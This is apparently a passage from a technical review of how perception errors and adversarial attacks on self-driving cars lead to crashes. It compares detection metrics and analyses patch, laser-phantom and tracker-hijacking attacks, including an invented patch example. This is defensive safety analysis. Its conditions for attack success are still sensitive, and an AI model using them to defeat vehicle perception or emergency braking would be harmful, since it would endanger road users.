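Neither Regulation 152 nor FMVSS 127 tests AEB against deliberate interference, such as an adversarial patch or a jammed radar. Both specify how the car must perform on a test track but let the carmaker choose the equipment, so a system that shares one camera with the cruise control can comply. FMVSS 127 requires the car to detect malfunctions, including a blocked sensor, and alert the driver. But a patch on another vehicle leaves the camera working normally, so it would not trigger this alert. UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks, but it does not include a track test of AEB under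 attack.

Consumer tests go further than the law in some respects. The European programme Euro NCAP added night-time pedestrian tests in 2018 and motorcycle tests in 2023. In the US, NHTSA planned to make its star ratings more demanding, but carmakers asked for more time. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that the changes will now apply from the 2027 model year.

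Test results partly predict how well AEB prevents crashes on the road. PARTS found that AEB prevented fewer rear-end crashes in models that had failed NHTSA's braking tests. But test results are a poor guide to situations the tests don't cover. In November 2026, Automotive Fleet reported on AAA's tests of four 2026 cars. AEB prevented collisions in standard junction scenarios, but three of the four cars failed to avoid a vehicle that turned into their path.

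### When perception has already failed

The PARTS figure is an average over crashes that mostly begin with a human mistake, so it does not show that AEB would prevent half of the rear-end crashes caused by perception errors. A driver looking at a phone does not see the car ahead, but the phone has no effect on the car's camera or radar. In an automated car, whatever made the main software miss an obstacle may also affect AEB.

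Suppose that 1,000 rear-end crashes would happen without AEB. Of these, 990 begin with a distracted driver and 10 with something that also makes the obstacle hard for sensors to detect. A system that prevents half of the 990 and none of the 10 is 49.5% effective on average. A system that prevents half of the 990 and all of the 10 is 50.5% effective. A field study could hardly distinguish the two, although only the second prevents crashes after a perception failure.

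AEB does worse than its average in the dark and against motorcycles, buses and trucks, and IIHS found no benefit for pedestrians on unlit roads. Some of these conditions also make objects harder for a driving system's main camera to detect, so AEB may be weakest in some of the situations where the main system most needs a backup.

AEB is sometimes unavailable, as in the Tempe crash, where it was switched off. According to UDV, drivers can also override it by steering or by pressing the accelerator by mistake. If a driving system sends steering or acceleration commands because it has not detected an obstacle, whether AEB can still brake depends on which commands the car gives priority.

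AEB may do better than the average suggests if it has its own radar and the error affects only the camera. In the OpenPilot simulations, an independent source of data made a large difference when the reported distance to the car ahead was false. PARTS did not separate camera-only systems from those that also use radar, so its figures cannot show how much a second sensor helps on the road. To measure that, researchers would need records of what each sensor detected when the main system made an error, including cases where AEB prevented the crash.

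## How to measure whether a perception error is dangerous

Engineers who find a perception error in testing have to judge how dangerous it is before it causes a crash. They usually start with a detection score, which averages over thousands of objects. They can use such scores to compare detectors, but not to determine whether a particular error would make a car hit something.

### What average scores leave out

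The most common score is mean average precision (mAP). It combines precision, the share of reported objects that exist, with recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, and averages the result over the classes of object. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) also takes the accuracy of the boxes into account:

NDS = ½ × [mAP + average of (1 − error)]

The average covers errors in position, size, orientation, velocity and other attributes, each with a maximum of 1.

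Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, point out that missing a distant parked car lowers mAP as much as missing a car that brakes hard just ahead. A false detection directly in front of the self-driving car lowers mAP about as much as one 30 metres behind it.

An attack's success rate per frame has the same weakness, and it also ignores the order of the misses. Stop-sign attacks have succeeded in over 70% of frames without affecting the drive, and *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites this as a central reason for closed-loop tests on hardware.

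Yet average scores can predict collisions well when used to compare detectors. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) trained eight lidar detectors, saved each at two stages of training, and drove all 16 versions along 36 routes in the CARLA simulator with the same tracker and planner. The correlation between a detector's score and its number of collisions was 0.91 for the nuScenes detection score (NDS) and 0.90 for average precision. It rose to 0.955 for a version of average precision that weighted nearby objects more heavily.

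This result is consistent with the criticism. A detector that misses more objects overall will usually miss more of those in the car's path, so the average is a good guide to ordinary errors. But an attack concentrates its errors on one object, which barely changes the average.

More detailed perception can lead to worse braking decisions in individual frames. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Pham Cong and Luong (2026) ran the same detector at low and high resolution and passed both sets of detections to a simple braking controller. They penalized each decision for braking too little, braking needlessly or changing commands. Across 850 recorded scenes, the higher resolution changed the penalty in 2,893 of 34,149 frames and increased it in 46.9% of those. In one frame, the detector found a bus that it had missed at low resolution. The bus was outside the car's path, but the software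 misjudged its position and the controller commanded hard braking.

### High scores and a crash

In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023), Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues searched for errors that a detection score would overlook. They built a system from a tracker and one of two planners, along with a statistical model of the errors that a camera-lidar detector typically makes. They adjusted the system until it had no collisions in five traffic situations, each tested with 100 random samples of these errors.

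Then they looked for errors that would still cause a crash. They first hid each surrounding vehicle completely to see which ones the car would hit. For those vehicles, they shortened the gap in detection as far as they could without preventing the crash. Finally, they replaced missed detections with slightly misplaced ones, keeping each change only if the score improved and the car still crashed.

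| Situation | Missed detections | Average position error | NDS (perfect = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car in lane | 63 of 473 | 0.55 m | 0.78 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 35 of 709 | 0.05 m | 0.96 |
| Overtaking a parked car | 2 of 341 | 0.21 m | 0.94 |
| Right turn | 6 of 813 | 0.14 m | 0.96 |
| Left turn | 1 of 384 | 0.12 m | 0.95 |

In most of the crashes, perception scored better than 99% of the detector's results on held-out nuScenes recordings. The errors occurred mainly when the car was close to the vehicle it hit. The tracker kept an undetected object for one second, so a single missed detection could not have deleted a track. In some cases, the search shifted successive detections so that the track moved, much as in tracker hijacking.

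A hundred random samples are also weak evidence of safety. If 1% of typical error patterns led to a crash, there would be a 37% chance that 100 random samples included none of them. But the dangerous patterns seem to be isolated, because small random changes to them were enough to prevent the crash while the scores stayed high. An attacker would therefore need to control the errors closely from frame to frame. Sadeghi and colleagues wrote the errors directly into the software, so they did not show that anyone could produce them with a patch or a laser. They also do not describe a separate emergency brake.

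### Comparing plans with and without the error

One alternative to a detection score is to run the planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and compare the results. Philion and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the probability that the car will be at each position over the next four seconds. Their measure, PKL, adds up the difference between the two predictions at each future time:

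PKL = sum over future times of Σ P(x) × ln[P(x) ÷ Q(x)]

P(x) is the probability of position x given the true objects, and Q(x) is the probability given the detected objects. Perfect detection gives a PKL of 0.

Suppose the car can only brake or carry on. With the true objects, the network gives braking a probability of 90%. If a missed pedestrian reduces this to 10%, the difference is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or 1.76. If a missed parked car reduces it only to 89%, the difference is 0.0005. PKL therefore gives more weight to near and fast-moving vehicles without anyone writing a rule to do so. When PKL and the standard scores disagreed about a scene, people agreed with PKL 79% of the time.

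PKL measures how much the plan changes, but not whether the change is dangerous. In the example, a phantom that raised the probability of braking from 10% to 90% would also score 1.76. This may be one reason similar measures did worse in the tests by Schreier and colleagues. The average distance between the two planned paths correlated with collisions at 0.77, compared with 0.90 for average precision.

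Pham Cong and Luong avoid this problem by comparing losses instead of plans:

decision value = loss with the original detections − loss with the improved detections

A positive value means that the improved detections led to a better decision. With the higher resolution, the detection measure and the decision value changed in opposite directions in 25% to 51% of the frames in which both changed, depending on which of four detection measures was used. However, the decision value covers only a single decision. When the researchers continued 70 drives in closed-loop simulation, the outcome over eight seconds agreed with the decision value in 57% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 73%. This result is too uncertain to show that the decision value predicts what happens next.

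Other versions don't require a full comparison. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes a form of average precision that counts only visible objects that significantly affect the plan, and treats an object as missed if the detector places it too far away. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a check that runs while driving. When a monitor flags a possible error, the software constructs a plausible alternative scene and calculates how much riskier the current plan would be in it. The check works only if the monitor detects the error.

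### Measuring the braking or steering an error demands

Planner-based measures give different answers for different planners. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate instead how hard any car would have to brake or steer. If the object ahead holds its speed, the necessary braking is:

braking = (closing speed)² ÷ [2 × (distance − closing speed × reaction time)]

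For a missed object, they take the highest braking rate required in any of the frames in which the detector missed it, and they also allow for the object's own acceleration. With their reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car travelling at 35 mph towards a stationary object needs to brake at about 3.5 m/s² if the object is 40 metres away, 4.8 m/s² at 30 metres and 8 m/s² at 20 metres. They call a miss critical if the required braking is at least 4 m/s² and imminent if it is above 6 m/s².

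A phantom causes harm through needless braking, so its measure depends on duration:

false speed reduction = duration of the phantom × average braking it demands

In one recording, a phantom that required braking at only 1.46 m/s² for 12 seconds scored 17.5 m/s, while one that required 6.4 m/s² for 1.5 seconds scored 9.5 m/s. The highest score was 200 m/s (720 km/h), far more speed than any car in the recordings could have lost, so the score's name is misleading for long-lasting phantoms.

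The steering measure is the sideways acceleration needed to get clear:

steering = 2 × sideways distance ÷ (time to collision − reaction time)²

A car that has to move 2.3 metres sideways with two seconds left needs a sideways acceleration of 1.6 m/s², a moderate swerve. With one second left, it needs 9.4 m/s², well above the 5 m/s² limit that the researchers assume. In one case, the car failed to detect another car ahead. Avoiding a collision required the maximum 10 m/s² by braking but only about 0.5 m/s² by steering. The car could safely steer around the obstacle only if the next lane were empty and something else had alerted it to the obstacle.

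Kaul and colleagues applied the measures to three detection and tracking systems on two public datasets. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their critical thresholds. On nuScenes, the measures also reversed the ranking of two systems. One reported fewer phantom cars than the other (36,239 against 40,172), but its phantoms would have required about 50% more needless braking in total because they lasted longer.

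However, the method counts far too many errors as critical, because it treats a collision as possible whenever two vehicles could physically meet, regardless of lanes and road edges. About 90% of the missed cars that it rated critical on nuScenes were outside the car's path. A stricter test rated only 2% of all missed objects critical, but it could overlook collisions that result from a later turn. The measure can also understate the danger of missing an obstacle for a long time, because the recordings come from cars whose drivers could see obstacles and slow down. A car that missed an obstacle would approach it faster. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the measures to find cases that deserve closer study, not to certify a car as safe.

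### Probing the planner with hypothetical objects

These measures need a list of the true objects, which a moving car does not have. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, describe a way to find out where a miss would matter before anyone knows whether an object is there. They insert an imaginary object into the planner's list, one position at a time, and record whether the planner's action changes:

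sensitive positions = every x for which plan(scene + object at x) ≠ plan(scene)

Their braking controller slows the car when stopping before an object in its path would take a deceleration of at least 1 m/s², and brakes hard from 3.5 m/s². At 10 m/s, the car needs 1 m/s² to stop for a stationary object 50 metres away, and 3.5 m/s² for one about 14 metres away. If the road is otherwise empty, missing a stationary object within 50 metres would therefore change what the controller does. If the car is already slowing for something else, only a miss within about 14 metres would. If it is already braking hard, no miss would, because the controller has no stronger action. The critical range works similarly, but it doesn't account for what the car is already doing.

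Probing addresses missed objects. To catch phantom and misplaced objects, the method also finds the detections that justify the car's current action and rechecks them. The researchers used both steps to choose which parts of a camera image to examine at high resolution. On three datasets, the car chose the same action as it would with a full high-resolution image in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, while processing about a quarter as many pixels. The method also found 41% to 75% of the objects that required braking but were missing from the low-resolution detections.

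In 465 closed-loop runs in CARLA, a simpler version braked hard unnecessarily 3.07 times per run, compared with 3.97 times with the full high-resolution image. Preventable collisions occurred in 0.4% of runs with the simpler version and 1.1% with the full image, a difference of only about three runs.

The method tests a single moment, so it shows where missing an object would matter but not how long the miss would have to last. Pham Cong and colleagues prove that their procedure returns the right action, but only for certain simple planners and under conditions that real images meet approximately. In an end-to-end model without an object list, there is nowhere to insert the imaginary object.

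### Tracing an error through the whole system

The survey of 121 papers by Zhang and colleagues uses a diagram to trace an attack from the sensor to the road. In this "propagation graph", each node is an attack, a software error or a physical consequence, and each arrow has a condition that must hold before the error can pass to the next node. The researchers rate each error by several attributes, of which three matter most here:

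- **Precision** is how closely the attacker can control the error. Weather, lighting and poor knowledge of the target reduce it.
- **Continuity** is how reliably the error recurs from frame to frame. An attack that succeeds in under 90% of frames can score no higher than "medium".
- **Distance** is how close the false or missing object is to the car. A collision or hard braking requires an error close enough to force an immediate response.

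The survey applies this to an attack that uses a laser to create a phantom car in lidar data. A phantom directly ahead would cause hard braking at once, but creating one within 5 metres is difficult with modern lidars, partly because a nearby object should return a dense cloud of points. A phantom farther away is easier to create and can still cause hard braking if the vehicle tracks it and predicts its motion, but the attacker has to move it convincingly over many frames.

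From the graphs, Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against sensor fusion. They also concluded that simplified test systems can exaggerate the danger. For example, earlier studies attacked a neural prediction program that Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. They found that errors that affect planning indirectly, such as a late detection or a wrong prediction, usually cause harm only in carefully arranged traffic situations.

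The graph shows which routes from attack to harm are possible, but not how likely they are. Its 90% limit is a rough judgement. For example, an attack that hides an object in 89% of frames falls below the limit, but if misses are independent, it has about a 50% chance of hiding the object in any given six consecutive frames. Under Apollo's settings, that is enough to delete a track.

Fifteen security researchers each reviewed the graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graph correct or largely correct on each of six points, but only 53% approved of how it represented uncertainty. These ratings are evidence that the graphs describe the papers accurately, but not that the attacks would work on the road.

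### An imagined report of 90% success

Suppose a newspaper reports that a printed sheet on the back of a parked car "fools self-driving cars 90% of the time". The example and its figures are invented. The study behind the claim measured the share of frames in which a camera detector missed the parked car, averaged over eight 5-metre distance bands from 45 metres down to 5.

The study should also have measured how often the detector misses the same car without the sheet. If that happens in 60% of frames, mostly at long range, the attack added only 30 percentage points to the miss rate.

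**At which distances does the detector work?** A car travelling at 30 mph and braking at 6 m/s² needs 15 metres to stop. Its camera takes 20 frames a second, and its tracker creates a track after four detections in a row. With the same average detection rate of 90%, the collision risk can differ greatly depending on how the rate varies with distance, even if misses are independent within each distance band.

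| Where the attack works | Approaches with no track at 15 m |
|---|---|
| 90% of frames at every distance | 99.6% |
| All frames, except only 20% of those between 20 and 15 m | 34% |
| All frames beyond 15 m, 60% of those closer | 100% |

**For how many consecutive frames does the attack work, and against which tracker?** Now suppose the tracker was already following the parked car before it came within 45 metres, and the attack hides the car in 90% of frames at every distance. The camera takes 44 frames between that distance and the last braking point. A tracker that deletes an object after 6 consecutive missed frames would almost certainly lose the car. One that needs 20 misses would lose it in about 41% of approaches, and one that needs 40 would lose it in about 2%. These figures assume that misses are independent, but a printed pattern's misses probably cluster, so the study should publish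 the lengths of the gaps as well as the average miss rate.

How dangerous the error is depends on the car's sensor fusion and AEB. The sheet affects only the camera, so a car that also has a lidar should stop normally if it accepts an object that either sensor reports. If it requires both sensors to agree, the lidar doesn't help. An AEB that uses the same misled detector wouldn't help either. An AEB with a working radar that starts braking at 6 m/s² when a car travelling at 30 mph is one second from impact at that speed would reduce the impact speed to about 10 mph.

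The outcome of the attack depends on the rest of the car. If the car relies on this camera alone, with no AEB and no attentive driver, the attack could cause a collision at full speed in nearly every approach. If the car has a second sensor and a permissive fusion rule, the attack might have no effect. The newspaper's figure is compatible with both. Only closed-loop drives could confirm these estimates, and many would be needed, because even 30 drives without a collision would not rule out a collision rate of almost 10%.

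The questions to ask depend on the attack. When an attack creates a phantom object, a long retention limit makes the result worse, and the harm depends on the traffic behind the car. For attacks on traffic signs that a car remembers by location, creating a false sign and hiding a real one need separate measures of success.

### Why component tests are still useful

Tests of individual components also matter, because a test of the whole car applies to only one version of one system, and the parts that stop an error can change. In the imagined example, an update that cut the retention limit from 40 frames to 6 would raise the chance of losing the parked car from 2% to near certainty, even if the detector stayed the same.

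Whether a perception error is dangerous also depends on the rest of the driving system. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested printed patches on three unmodified driving programs in CARLA. Patches meant to make the car stop often worked across programs, but patches meant to make it steer wrongly could mislead the neural network and still fail, because some programs have separate control software or rules that can overrule the network. Two of the three, for example, ignore the network's path if it points too far from the next GPS target. Such a rule protects the car but doesn't fix the network's weakness, which could still be dangerous in another program that uses the same network without the rule.

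Attackers also adapt. Wang and colleagues redesigned existing stop-sign attacks, and the new versions often succeeded where the originals had failed. A failed attack on a whole system is therefore good evidence that the system can resist that attack, but much weaker evidence that it can resist the next one. Measuring the detector's miss rate at each distance would have revealed the weakness earlier.

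Component tests are also faster than simulated driving. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to calculate a detector's scores from recorded data and three days to test it in simulation. A team that changes its detector every week can't run every version through a full set of drives, but it can use component tests to choose which versions and errors to examine further.

Component tests would be more useful for judging whether an error is dangerous if they reported the miss rate at each distance, the lengths of the gaps in detection and the results for an unaltered object. Engineers could then recalculate the risk whenever they changed the tracker, the fusion rule or the brakes, and repeat the closed-loop drives where the result had changed.
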